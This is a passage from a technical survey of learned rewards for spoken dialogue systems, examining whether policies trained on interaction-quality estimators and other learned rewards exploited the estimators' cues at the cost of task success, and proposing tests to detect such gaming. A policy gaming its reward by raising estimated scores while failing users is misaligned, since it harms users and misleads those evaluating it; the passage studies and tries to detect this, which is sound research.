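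Some errors in the reward can help training. A policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs because they are common and score above average. If the reward wrongly scores them low, the policy moves away from them and may find the best outputs sooner than it would with the correct reward. This resembles the result in the harder bus domain, where policies trained on an imperfect estimate of quality beat those trained on task success itself. But those policies were trained with GP-SARSA, which works differently from a policy gradient method, so the theorem doesn't explain that result.

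Shang and colleagues also designed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the trained language model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. This is partly because an estimator that is a good reward for one initial policy can be a poor one for another.

A direct test of the IQ estimators would be simple but laborious. Raters would use the same 16 rules to score calls made with the trained policy, and researchers would compare those scores with the estimator's. The 2017 calls with paid users came closest to this, because each had both a caller's rating and an estimate. But the published curves show only averages, so we can't tell from them how well the ratings and estimates agreed on individual calls.

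Newer work still often checks an estimator only once. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) verifies a satisfaction estimator against human labels, then freezes it and uses it to judge new models' replies. *HARPO* (2026) trains a conversational recommendation system with a learned satisfaction reward and also uses that reward to evaluate the system. It reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 between the reward's scores and independent human judgements, and treats the human evaluation as the main evidence.

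Another option is to keep retraining the estimator as the policy changes. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (2019) does this with a reward inferred from human dialogues instead of quality ratings. It alternates between training the estimator and training the policy, so the estimator keeps learning from the current policy's behavior. But training the two against each other causes other problems, and *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (2023) proposes returning to an estimator trained independently of the policy.

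## Did the policies exploit the estimator's cues?

In simulation, policies trained on the IQ reward usually raised estimated quality, but many of them also gave fewer users the right result. To tell whether a policy exploited the estimator or improved the interaction, we need to check which cues it changed and whether those changes helped users.

### Which cues a policy can change

The 16 inputs of the support vector machine (SVM) differ in how much say the policy has over them.

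| What determines the value | Features |
|---|---|
| The policy | Same question as in the previous turn?; repeated questions in the last three exchanges; type of system action; system questions in the last three exchanges; is the action a confirmation? |
| The policy and the user | Number of exchanges |
| The user and the recogniser | Recognition status; three features for confidence, three for successful recognitions and three for rejections |

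The policy can still influence the ten recogniser features, because a plain "yes" is usually easier to recognise than the name of a cuisine. Better recognition probably helps the user, but the other six features can improve without any benefit to the user.

The system can avoid an immediate repetition by asking a different question in between, though the caller still hears the same question twice. It can produce a confirmation by asking about something it already knows for certain. Whether that confirmation raises or lowers the estimate depends on the SVM's weights, which the papers on the trained policies do not report. If questions lower the estimate, the system can recommend a restaurant before asking about the price. This also shortens the call, but the caller may end up somewhere too expensive.

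The IQ reward narrows these options because it uses only the estimate after the last exchange. A typical call ends with a recommendation and a goodbye, so the system's last action is a statement, not a confirmation or a repeated question, whatever happened earlier. This fixes three of the five features that the policy controls. The policy can still change the number of questions and repeated questions in the last three exchanges, and the length of the call. So with the SVM as its reward, a policy gains nothing directly from an early confirmation. It can also repeat questions early in the call and lose reward only for the extra turns.

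With the BiLSTM, which reads every exchange, an early confirmation or repetition can still affect the final estimate.

### Recognition without a recogniser

PyDial's simulator has no audio to recognise, so *ErrorModel.py*, a file in the toolkit's source code by Cambridge University's CUED Dialogue Systems Group, simulates the recogniser's output. It starts from the act that the simulated user intended and generates a list of hypotheses, some of them corrupted, each with a confidence score. It then divides every score by the sum of the scores, so that they add up to 1. Two hypotheses with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, end up at 0.75 and 0.25.

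By default, the list has only one entry. Dividing its score by itself always gives 1, so a misheard request gets the same confidence as a correct one. The experiments may well have used longer lists, though the 2017 paper on restaurants, hotels and laptops doesn't give the length. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) defined standard test conditions for PyDial. These include an error model with 41 parameters, which come from real data and include the variability of confidence scores. Ultes's BiLSTM experiments and Ultes and Maier's later ones used these conditions.

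Recognition status is a bigger problem. The error model returns acts and scores, with no value for a failed recognition or for silence. According to its documentation, PyDial also sets the simulated user's probability of an empty response to zero by default. A simulated mishearing therefore produces a wrong act, where a telephone recogniser might have rejected the utterance. Whoever connected the quality estimator to the simulator had to decide what counts as a rejection, perhaps a score below some threshold, but the papers don't describe the rule. CUED Dialogue Systems Group's *Evaluation* page, part of the toolkit's documentation, doesn't describe it either and lists only two ready-made rewards, both based on task success.

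If the simulator produced no rejections, six of the ten recogniser features would be constant after the third exchange, and the count of successful recognitions would equal the number of exchanges. Only the three confidence features would still add information. On the original bus calls, the number of rejections was the most informative feature. Without it, differences between simulated calls would depend largely on what the system asked and how long it took, the cues a policy can change most easily.

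### Higher estimates on a perfect line

The simulations without speech errors are useful here because the recogniser features should hardly vary. In the 2017 simulations by Ultes and colleagues, training on IQ instead of task success raised estimated IQ by 0.3 for Cambridge hotels without shortening the calls. For San Francisco hotels, the estimate rose from 3.10 to 3.36 and the calls were slightly longer. Success was one percentage point lower in both domains. Ultes later got a similar result for Cambridge restaurants, where the estimate rose from 3.64 to 3.90, calls grew from 4.68 to 4.88 turns, and success was 99% instead of 100%.

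These calls had no speech recognition errors and didn't get shorter, so the gain most likely came from what the system asked in the last three exchanges. This is fairly good evidence that the policies responded to the cues they controlled. It isn't evidence of harm, because a half-trained policy can repeat questions needlessly even without recognition errors, and callers would be glad if it stopped.

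Exploitation seems more likely in the TV domain, because success fell by six points there while the estimate rose and the calls stayed about as long. When the user's input arrives without errors, a system can still fail by recommending a product before it knows all the user's constraints, or by leaving a request unanswered. An early recommendation also replaces a question with a statement, which could raise the estimate. But Ultes and colleagues don't describe the failed calls, and the figures come from only three policies per reward.

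### Fewer repetitions

The 2017 paper comments on cues only once, about the experiment with paid callers. Ultes and colleagues write that training on IQ reduced the number of system repetitions, and that this "may be linked" to the repeated-question feature. They give no counts, only the two example calls described earlier, about European and international food. The first, rated 1, came from a policy trained on task success, and the second, rated 4, came from one trained on IQ.

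The call rated 1 contains three immediate repetitions. The call rated 4 contains none, because a question about price separates its two requests for confirmation. These are the features under the policy's control at the end of each call:

| Feature after the last exchange | Call rated 1 | Call rated 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same question as in the previous turn? | no | no |
| Type of system action | statement | statement |
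| Is the action a confirmation? | no | no |
| Repeated questions, last three exchanges | 1 | 0 |
| System questions, last three exchanges | 2 | 2, or 1 if confirmations don't count |
| Exchanges | 7 | 6 |

By the end, two of the three repetitions have dropped out of the window. The calls differ by one repeated question, one exchange and possibly one question. These differences alone are unlikely to account for three points on a five-point scale. More likely, the recogniser did much worse in the first call. The system repeated its welcome message after the caller had asked for expensive European food, which suggests that it got nothing usable from that sentence. If so, the two calls mostly illustrate the effect of line quality.

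The double confirmation seems to have an ordinary explanation, although it looks like a way around the cue. The caller answered the first confirmation with "international" instead of "yes", which the system may not have accepted. When it asked again, the caller said yes.

The policy also probably couldn't have planned the gap. Casanueva and colleagues describe a belief state that contains probabilities for each slot and some general information, such as whether the system has already offered a venue. If the belief state doesn't record the last question, a policy can't deliberately wait one turn before repeating it. The policy can only favour actions that tend to be followed by a different action. When a recogniser returns nothing, the belief state may hardly change, and a fixed policy will choose the same action again. This could explain the three questions about price in the first call.

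Fewer repetitions are weak evidence of gaming, because the turn penalty in both rewards also discourages wasted questions. A count of questions that the system repeated after one or two other turns would have been much more informative. It would have shown whether the policy had only delayed its repetitions.

### The hotel result and its rerun

Among the noisy 2017 simulations, the one for Cambridge hotels at a 15% error rate looks most like a policy exploiting the estimator. Training on interaction quality (IQ) raised the average IQ reward from about 1.2 to 4.5, while the success rate fell by 13 percentage points. About 2.6 points of the gain in reward came from higher IQ estimates and 0.7 from shorter calls.

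In Ultes's rerun, the policies trained on IQ averaged an estimated IQ of 2.88 over 7.26 turns, and those trained on task success averaged 2.90 over 6.28 turns. The IQ reward was therefore about 2.1 for the policies trained on it and 3.2 for the others. A policy that exploits its reward should at least score well on it, but the policies trained on IQ did worse than the others on both the IQ and task-success rewards, so they had probably learned badly.

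The rerun doesn't rule out that the 2017 policies exploited the estimator's cues, since they did raise their reward. But the success rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to errors in the ratings. *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) varied the size of the success bonus without using the quality estimator. For Cambridge hotels, a bonus of 30 instead of 20 raised the success rate from 75.1% to 79.8%, with calls of almost the same length. For laptops, a bonus of 47 raised it from 44.6% to 54.6%. According to the paper, if the bonus is too small, the system may offer unsuitable results before it has found out what the user wants, and if it is too large, the system becomes insensitive to irritating behaviour such as repetition.

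Success is probably worth well under 20 points under the IQ reward, so a policy would give up some of it even if every rating were accurate. This could explain some or all of the loss in the hotel domain. Testing this would require comparing the estimates for the failed calls with human ratings of the same calls. If people also rated those calls highly, the estimates were accurate and the reward gave too little weight to finding the right hotel.

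### Scores from the training estimator

All the gains in estimated IQ share the weakness of the first bus trial: the model that supplied the reward also supplied the score.

Ultes's comparison of the SVM and the BiLSTM offered a simple way to improve on this because it had two estimators. Ultes scored the policies trained on task success with both estimators, but each IQ-trained policy only with the estimator that had trained it. The table gives the averages over five domains.

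| Error rate | Scored by | Trained on task success | Trained on SVM | Trained on BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | SVM | 3.23 | 3.65 | not reported |
| | BiLSTM | 3.31 | not reported | 3.48 |
| 15% | SVM | 2.76 | 3.10 | not reported |
| | BiLSTM | 3.02 | not reported | 3.20 |
| 30% | SVM | 2.49 | 2.80 | not reported |
| | BiLSTM | 2.78 | not reported | 2.97 |

The BiLSTM's ratings of calls handled by the SVM-trained policies are missing, and they would help show whether those policies gamed the SVM. At a 15% error rate, training on the SVM raised the SVM's average estimate by 0.34. If the BiLSTM had rated the same calls at about 3.02, no better than the calls of policies trained on task success, most of the gain would have been specific to the SVM. A rating of 3.3 would have made the case for a real improvement somewhat stronger.

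It would be only somewhat stronger because both estimators learned from the same bus calls and the same basic features, so they may share blind spots. But their averages differ on calls by the policies trained on task success, by 0.08 without errors and by 0.29 at a 30% error rate, so the comparison might still have been informative. It would have taken little work, since the calls already existed and Ultes only had to run the other model on them.

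The reported gains are smaller with the BiLSTM (0.17 to 0.19) than with the SVM (0.31 to 0.42). This doesn't necessarily mean that the BiLSTM, the better estimator, was harder to game. Part of the difference may be due to scale, because the BiLSTM's ratings vary less in general. For the policies trained on task success, its ratings fall by 0.53 between a perfect line and the worst one, while the SVM's fall by 0.74.

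### Forty thousand training dialogues

Longer training should give a policy more opportunity to exploit any flaw in its reward. Most of the experiments stopped after 1,000 dialogues, but Ultes and Maier (2020), in *Similarity Scoring for Dialogue Behaviour Comparison*, continued to 40,000. They used the BiLSTM reward in the Cambridge restaurant domain, with no speech errors and a cooperative simulated user. They trained three policies for each reward and tested each policy on 100 dialogues after every 1,000 training dialogues. In the table, figures before the slash are for policies trained on task success, and figures after it are for policies trained on IQ. The last column applies the IQ reward formula to the averages.

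| Training dialogues | Task success rate | Average estimated IQ | Turns | IQ reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% / 99% | 3.78 / 3.85 | 4.46 / 4.44 | 9.4 / 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 100% / 98% | 3.81 / 3.80 | 4.32 / 4.47 | 9.7 / 9.5 |
| 20,000 | 100% / 97% | 3.86 / 3.73 | 4.15 / 4.62 | 10.2 / 9.0 |
| 30,000 | 100% / 96% | 3.71 / 3.87 | 4.49 / 4.41 | 9.1 / 9.9 |
| 40,000 | 100% / 94% | 3.77 / 3.77 | 4.35 / 4.75 | 9.5 / 9.1 |

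The policies trained on task success reached a 100% success rate and mostly stayed there, while the success rate of those trained on IQ fell from 99% to 94%. If the 300 test dialogues were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop.

However, the IQ reward also fell, from 9.8 to 9.1. By the end of training, the estimate had fallen slightly and the calls were longer. The policies trained on task success even received a higher IQ reward (9.5) than those trained to maximise it. Averaged over the nine reported training stages, the two groups' IQ rewards were practically equal, at 9.6 for IQ training and 9.5 for task-success training. This looks like unstable learning rather than gaming, which should have raised the reward.

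The figures at 30,000 dialogues fit gaming better, because estimated IQ was at its highest, 3.87, when success had already fallen to 96%. But one stage out of nine is weak evidence when the reward fluctuates by almost a point. The experiment also left little room for gaming. After 1,000 dialogues in the easiest domain with a 0% error rate, the policies were already close to the best reward anyone obtained there. Training on 40,000 hotel dialogues at a 15% error rate would have been a much better test.

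Ultes and Maier compare the policies' decisions but don't discuss the fall in success. They collected dialogue states from test calls, gave each state to two policies and counted how often both chose exactly the same action. After 40,000 dialogues, two policies trained on task success agreed in 51% to 90% of states, depending on the pair. Agreement was 33% to 68% between two policies trained on IQ, and 29% to 65% between one trained on task success and one trained on IQ. Ultes and Maier conclude that changing the random seed affects the learned behaviour about as much as changing the reward.

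Agreement was much higher when they compared only the type of action, such as asking or confirming. It was 84% to 93% between policies trained on task success, 80% to 88% between policies trained on IQ, and 75% to 87% between the two groups. The policies had learned roughly the same strategy but often asked about different things. The slightly lower agreement between the groups may be an effect of the reward, but the drop is small compared with the differences between seeds.

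This makes it risky to draw conclusions from any single policy. If one policy trained on IQ repeats itself less than one trained on task success, a change of seed alone might have produced the difference. The two example calls from 2017 came from one policy each.

### One policy, eleven weightings

A year later, Ultes and Maier found a way to compare rewards without training a separate policy, with its own random seed, for each one. In their study of blended rewards, where w is the weight of success, they used the learning method from the reward-balancing paper. It draws a random weighting for each training dialogue and gives the weights to the policy as an additional input. After training, one can set w to any value and see what the same policy does, having learned from the same dialogues.

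To examine these decisions, they constructed 252 dialogue states. The restaurant domain has three slots: food, area and price range. For each slot in turn, they varied the probability of a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 levels, and set the other two slots to every combination of 0 and 1:

3 slots × 21 levels × 4 combinations = 252 states.

The probe recorded only the action that each of five policies would take if it were in a given state, for each state and at 11 weightings from w = 0 (IQ only) to w = 1 (success only). The probe itself did not include the noise or the uncooperative user of the training calls.

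The policies chose to confirm more often as the weight on interaction quality (IQ) increased. In many states, the system confirmed when IQ had a high weight but made an open request when success had a high weight. The states in which it recommended a restaurant stayed mostly the same. The action differed between w = 0 and w = 1 in 31% of states. At the recommended weighting of w = 0.6, 19% of the actions differed from those at w = 0 and 13% from those at w = 1.

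These are the best data on learned behaviour in this line of work, but they have limits. In every state, at least two of the three slots are completely certain or completely empty, so the probe doesn't cover a system that is unsure of both the area and the food. The states don't vary the previous question, so they can't reveal delayed repetitions. Some policies recommended nothing in any of the 252 states, yet gave users the right result in most real test calls, so the probe must have missed very important states.

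The probe also gives all states equal weight, however rarely they occur. In 2020, policies agreed much less often on constructed states than on states from actual calls, partly because training may never have reached some of the constructed ones. The share of confirmations in the probe is not the share a user would hear, which Ultes and Maier do not report.

The learning method imposes a further limit. Its kernel, the function that defines how similar two situations are, is

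k = δ(a, a′) · (k_lin(b, b′) + k_lin(w, w′)),

where δ is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise, b is the belief state, and k_lin is a linear kernel. Because the terms for belief state and weighting are added together, the estimated value of an action also splits into two parts:

Q(b, a, w) = f_a(b) + g_a(w).

Changing w shifts the value of confirming relative to asking by the same amount in every belief state. The policy can therefore learn to confirm more in general as quality gains weight, but it can't learn to do so only when it is unsure. The first states to switch are those where the two actions already had similar values. If Ultes and Maier kept this kernel in 2021, the shift towards confirmations reflects an average preference and is little evidence of where confirming helps. Cambridge restaurants was also the only domain where the reward-balancing paper found that the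 method led to poorly chosen weights, and the paper suggested the kernel as a possible cause.

### Do the extra confirmations help?

Ultes and Maier interpret the result favourably, as a sign that "a proper grounding strategy increases user satisfaction". Grounding means making sure that both sides have understood the same thing, and advising designers to do this is reasonable. If the system has probably recognised "north" correctly but might be wrong, "You want the north, right?" shows the caller that the answer registered, while "What part of town?" makes the caller answer again.

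But the user in this experiment was a program, and the satisfaction was the SVM's estimate. Success was also lowest with IQ alone, when confirmations were most frequent. If the extra confirmations had cleared up many misunderstandings, more users would probably have got the right restaurant. The comparison isn't conclusive, because changing the weights affects every action, not just confirmations.

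On the other reading, the policies confirmed because confirmations produce favourable cues. The repeated-question feature is a more plausible source of these cues than the feature that marks a system action as a confirmation, which for the SVM covers only the last exchange, normally a recommendation. If the system has asked for the area and is still unsure of the answer, asking again counts as a repetition but confirming doesn't. Switching to confirmations also changes a second feature if they don't count as system questions. Replacing requests with confirmations, as the policies did, would improve the estimate in this way whether or not it helped the user.

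The stricter blend tests for a different form of gaming. Its success gate gives no quality bonus for failed calls, so a policy gains nothing by making a wrong recommendation go smoothly. With all the weight on quality, the gate raised success by only two points, but it should have recovered most of the lost success if such calls had been the main cause. In each of the five gated policies, success was 3 to 10 percentage points lower with IQ alone than with success alone, and estimated IQ was higher. So the trade-off isn't the result of one bad seed, and it persists when failed calls get no quality bonus.

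This suggests that the main cause is that success earns little reward. Even with the gate, a successful call that ends with an estimate of 2 earns only 5 points before the turn penalty when w = 0. The result is worse for users, but it didn't require the estimator to be wrong about whether the call went well.

The comparison between the two versions is noisy, however. The gated and ungated formulas are identical at w = 1, but the gated version had a success rate of 87% and an estimated IQ of 2.31, while the ungated version had 90% and 1.96. These gaps could be chance, or training at the other weightings could have affected the shared policy. Either way, they are as large as most of the differences to be explained. Ultes and Maier suggest that the gate raises estimated IQ by removing the noise of failed training calls, but the gated version's advantage is larger at w = 1, where the gate doesn't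 change the formula, than at w = 0.

An experiment could distinguish useful confirmation from exploitation of the estimator's cue. In states where a policy confirms at w = 0 but asks an open question at w = 1, the experimenter would choose between the two actions at random and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. If confirming is useful, the correct value should become more probable after the user's reply, and more calls should succeed. Raters who don't know which action was chosen at random should also prefer the calls with confirmation. If confirming raises only the estimator's score, the policy is exploiting the cue. Most of this experiment could be run in simulation, where the user's goal is known, but the ratings would require people.

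An easier experiment would be to remove the two repeated-question features, retrain the SVM and train new policies on it. If the extra confirmations disappeared, those features would be the probable cause. The experiment wouldn't show whether callers liked being asked to confirm.

### Checks that the studies made

Four papers measured task success separately from estimated quality: the 2017 paper on restaurants, hotels and laptops, the BiLSTM paper, and two by Ultes and Maier, one on similarity and one on blended rewards. This is the most important check, and it revealed the losses. Only the 2017 paper also collected ratings from people. The similarity paper compared the policies' decisions across seeds and rewards, and the blending paper compared them across weightings.

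None of these four papers scored an IQ-trained policy with an estimator other than the one that trained it. None had raters apply the LEGO corpus's rules to the new calls, retrained an estimator without a suspicious cue, or counted questions that the system repeated after a gap. The abstract of Ultes and Maier's longer 2021 journal article mentions no separate test for gaming.

Ultes and Maier planned a human evaluation to compare policies trained on their recommended blend of success and IQ with policies trained on either alone. To detect gaming, the researchers would also have to check each of the system's recommendations against the caller's task.

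## Rewards learned from scored dialogues, comparisons and live callers

The IQ estimators depended on ratings of every exchange in a call. Between 2012 and 2016, other groups learned dialogue rewards from simpler judgements: one score for a whole call, the order of two scores, or a caller's yes or no. One group also kept collecting judgements while the policy was learning, which nobody did with an IQ estimator.

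### One score for a whole call

El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, used 740 calls to a system for booking a technician to repair a landline. After each call, the user filled in a questionnaire, which gave the call a single score between −1 and 1.

Such a score doesn't show which of the system's choices earned it. If the system receives it only at the end, the learning algorithm has to work this out by trial and error over many calls. El Asri and colleagues wanted a reward after every step, and they called their first method reward shaping. It gives each dialogue state s a value V(s), roughly the average score of the calls that passed through s. Moving from s to s′ then earns

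R(s, s′) = γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count slightly less. The first step also earns the value of the starting state.

Take an invented call with γ = 1 and a starting state worth 0.2:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller names a date | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The date turns out not to be free | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Caller accepts another date | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

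The rewards add up to 0.8, including the 0.2 for the starting state. The values in between cancel, as they do with a reward for each change in IQ, so the total is the value of the final state. Every call that ends in that state gets 0.8, whatever its caller thought of it.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding differences of this kind to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here, though, the differences make up nearly all of the reward. El Asri and colleagues concede that the method works only if the final state is a good indicator of how the call went.

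On 200 held-out calls, the inferred reward totals differed from the users' scores by 0.31 on average, on a scale two points wide. Some of the worst errors came from calls in which users accepted a different appointment from the one they had planned. Users rated these calls poorly, but the system's final state recorded only that they had accepted an appointment. The inferred reward therefore overrated these calls and underrated those that ended with the right appointment. A smooth call that ends with the wrong restaurant can be overrated for the same reason. El Asri and colleagues found this problem by comparing inferred and real scores call by call, before they had trained any policy. In *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin later proposed a remedy that uses exact knowledge of task completion in a corpus of scored calls.

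The first policies came a year after the first paper, in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013). The paper used 600 simulated restaurant dialogues in which the system chose its actions at random, and a formula in place of human scores. The formula gave 0.25 points for each of the three slots filled correctly and subtracted 0.75 for each wrong one, 3 for each empty one and 0.015 per turn. A policy trained with the shaped reward then averaged 0.13 on this formula, compared with 0.01 for one that received the score only at the end. Neither policy left any slot empty, so the first must have got about 2.55 of the three slots right and the second about 2.39. The margin of error on each average score is about 0.1, so the difference could be chance.

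The design of this test is better than its result. The formula counted correct slots, which the system couldn't observe. El Asri and colleagues scored the finished policies with this formula rather than the reward they had inferred from it, so a policy that had learned only to collect the inferred reward could have scored badly.

### Fitting step rewards to the scores

Their second method estimates step rewards that add up to the scores, without using state values. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) developed it further. Inverse reinforcement learning normally infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In the score-based version, the expert only has to score dialogues, whether good or bad.

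The method describes each state by a list of features φ(s) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(s). For a dialogue h, let μ(h) be the discounted sum of the features over all its steps. The total reward is then θ·μ(h), and the method picks the weights that bring these totals closest to the scores v:

θ = argmin (1/n) Σ_i (v_i − θ·μ(h_i))².

This is ordinary least-squares regression. Suppose that three callers score their calls from 1 to 10, and leave out the discount:

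| Call | Understood turns | Rejected turns | Bookings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Calls A and C differ by two rejected turns and four points, so each rejected turn is worth −2. Call B has one more rejected turn and one more understood turn than A and scores three points less, so an understood turn is worth −1. The booking is therefore worth 10. If the recogniser rejected the caller's third reply in call B, the regression divides the call's score of 5 into −1, −1, −2 and −1 for the four turns and +10 for the booking. With hundreds of real calls, no weights fit every score exactly, so the regression uses those that give the smallest squared error.

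The regression can separate the effects of two kinds of step only if they don't always occur together. In the landline system, one part of the dialogue always followed another, so infinitely many sets of weights fitted the scores equally well. El Asri and colleagues had to add a penalty on large weights to choose among them.

The 2016 paper also proves a bound on how much a policy can lose by following the inferred reward. If ε is the excess error of the fit on scored dialogues, then

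average squared loss ≤ [2(C₁ + C₂) / (1 − γ)²] · (λ_M / λ_m) · ε.

The ratio λ_M/λ_m grows when some steps nearly always occur together. C₁ and C₂ measure how much more often the truly best policy and the trained policy, respectively, visit certain states than those states appear in the reference data. If a trained policy spends 30% of its time in a state that makes up 2% of those data, C₂ is at least 15, and the guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The bound therefore quantifies the risk that an estimator is accurate on the old system's calls but poor on the new policy's. It also assumes that scores are sums of step rewards plus random noise, and a systematic error, such as overrating wrong appointments, violates that assumption.

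For the dialogue experiment, El Asri and colleagues used 1,734 real conversations about scheduling appointments, which users had rated from 1 to 10. They fitted a regression to predict these ratings from the number of turns, the number of speech-recognition rejections, the average recognition confidence and task completion. They then used the regression to score simulated dialogues in which the system chose actions at random. The score-based method turned these scores into step rewards, which were used to train a policy with SARSA for 5,000 more dialogues. The table gives the learned policies' averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

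| Policy | Estimated satisfaction | Turns | Rejections | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8.27 | 6.55 | 0.73 | 0.878 |
| Learned, 500 scored dialogues | 8.37 | 5.57 | 0.54 | 0.796 |
| Learned, 1,500 scored dialogues | 8.45 | 4.78 | 0.44 | 0.790 |

Estimated satisfaction rose by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while task completion fell by about a tenth. Policies trained on IQ often showed the same pattern. El Asri and colleagues consider this a better compromise, since callers care a lot about call length.

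They may be right, because task completion was one of the regression's four inputs and the regression still scored the shorter calls higher. The loss in task completion may also not have affected the user. Task completion here means how well the agreed slot suited the user plus half of how well it suited the system. The hand-written policy normally held out for slots that suited the system, so a policy that accepts sooner scores lower on that part even if the user gets an equally good appointment. The paper reports only the combined figure.

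In the rated conversations, only one slot suited both sides. The simulation had 30 slots with graded preferences, so the regression was scoring compromises that the real users had never faced. As in the IQ experiments, the same model scored the dialogues in both training and the final evaluation. El Asri and colleagues inferred the reward once, from random dialogues, and never updated it with dialogues from the trained policy. They reported task completion separately but did not otherwise check whether the policy was exploiting the reward.

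### Which of two dialogues went better

Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, learned a reward from the order of the ratings and ignored their size, because two raters who agree about a dialogue can still give it different numbers. Their Japanese paper on the same work, *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), gives the example of a harsh rater who awards a 3 where a lenient one awards a 6.

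Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues studied conversations in which one person mainly listens. A system that plays the listener has no task to complete, so it can't use the standard reward. The researchers recorded 1,260 conversations between human listeners and speakers and labelled every sentence with one of 32 dialogue acts, such as a greeting or a question. Two annotators then imagined themselves as the speaker in each conversation and rated how well they would have felt listened to, from 1 to 7.

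Nobody compared two conversations directly. Sugiyama and colleagues computed the comparisons from one annotator's ratings e:

o_ij = 1 if e_i > e_j, and −1 if e_i < e_j.

They used only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points, because smaller differences could easily be accidental. For example, three conversations rated 6, 4 and 3 give two comparisons, 6 over 4 and 6 over 3. In their main setting, 700 training conversations produced 149,515 pairs.

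The reward θ(s, s′) is a number for each transition from one type of speaker act to another, so 32 acts allow at most 1,024 numbers. From these the method computes Q(s, a), the reward to expect over the next two steps if the listener answers act s with act a. The estimated rating of a conversation is the sum of Q over all its steps. The objective is

L(θ) = (pairs in the annotator's order) / (all pairs).

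The algorithm starts with some reward, estimates all the ratings and finds the pairs in the wrong order. For each of these pairs, it adjusts θ to raise the estimate for the better conversation and lower the estimate for the worse one. It then repeats the process. Pairs already in the right order have no effect, however close their estimates are.

Sugiyama and colleagues compared this with using the ratings directly as rewards and with an inverse reinforcement learning method that learned only from the highly rated conversations. The first column of results below comes from training on one annotator's ratings and testing on the other's. The second uses only conversations that the two annotators rated within a point of each other.

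| Method | Rank correlation, all conversations | Rank correlation, annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of ratings | 0.200 | 0.363 |
| Ratings as rewards | 0.069 | 0.218 |
| Highly rated conversations only | −0.001 | 0.285 |
| The other annotator | 0.211 | 0.817 |

Learning from order did best in both settings and ordered significantly more pairs correctly than the other two methods. These results support learning from order rather than size.

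Sugiyama and colleagues also conclude that their reward could replace an annotator, since its correlation of 0.200 is close to the 0.211 between the two annotators. But the figures are close mostly because the annotators agreed so little. Where they did agree, the learned reward's correlation was much lower, at 0.363 against 0.817.

Sugiyama and colleagues learned a reward but did not use it to train a system that talked to people. They left a test with real users for later, so they had no new dialogues for updating the reward or checking whether a system exploited it. They acknowledge that the method can't handle what people say. The reward depends on the types of act and not on their content, which a policy could have exploited in an obvious way. If sympathy usually leads to rewarded responses, a system could sympathise with everything, including good news.

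### Neural networks that predict success

Su and colleagues in Cambridge returned to the narrower question of whether a call had succeeded. In 2015 they trained networks on simulated dialogues that were automatically labelled for success. Because a simulated user states its whole goal, the labels show whether the system delivered what the user asked for. They expected the networks to judge this in real calls without being told the caller's goal.

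Su and colleagues tried a recurrent network, which updates its internal state after each turn, and a convolutional network, which slides filters along the sequence of turns. Both output one probability that the whole call succeeded. If it exceeds 0.5, the system gets the usual 20 points. With 18,000 training dialogues, the networks labelled more than 93% of test dialogues correctly. The recurrent network did better with only 1,000, so they used it to train policies on calls from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

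The comparison policies learned from callers' answers, filtered against the assigned task. They needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones, while the network could use every call. Su and colleagues then stopped the learning and collected 600 new calls, 100 for each of the three policies trained with each reward. Callers reported success in 89.5% of calls with the network-trained policies and 84.9% with the comparison policies. The difference is less than twice its standard error, so it is fair to describe the network-trained policies as "at least as good".

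Ultes and colleagues did not run a test like this, with fixed policies, when they trained on IQ with paid callers. If the policies had learned to make failed calls look successful to the network, callers' reports should have been worse, but they were not. Callers also gave what the paper calls a quality rating, which averaged 3.94 and 3.77 out of 5. They were asked whether they thought the dialogue had been successful, so the rating measured degrees of success more than how pleasant the call was. Su and colleagues did not update the network on the new policy's calls.

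The other limit was that the input, 617 numbers per turn, was specific to restaurants. Vandyke and colleagues, whose success classifier worked across several domains, also introduced a smaller input of 74 numbers, which Su and colleagues adopted a year later. It contains the caller's most likely intention, the system's beliefs about each concept in the domain, the type of system action and the turn number. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, another 2015 paper, by Su, Vandyke and colleagues, used recurrent networks to spread a call's total reward over its turns. El Asri and colleagues had pursued the same aim earlier.

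### Asking only when unsure

A network trained in simulation depends on the simulator's assumptions about how people talk, and someone has to build the simulator. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, avoided simulation by learning the policy and the success predictor together from live callers. Their system asked callers for feedback only when the predictor's estimate was uncertain. They had dismissed comparisons as too costly, mistakenly believing that Sugiyama and colleagues had asked users to rank pairs of dialogues.

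The predictor takes an input of fixed size, but calls vary in length. Su and colleagues therefore trained a bidirectional LSTM to compress each call's sequence of 74-number turns into 64 numbers, the dialogue embedding d, which is the average of the network's internal states over all turns. A second LSTM reconstructs the original sequence from d, and training reduces the reconstruction error. This requires no labels, and Su and colleagues used 8,565 recorded calls from earlier restaurant experiments. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the calls were arranged largely by length.

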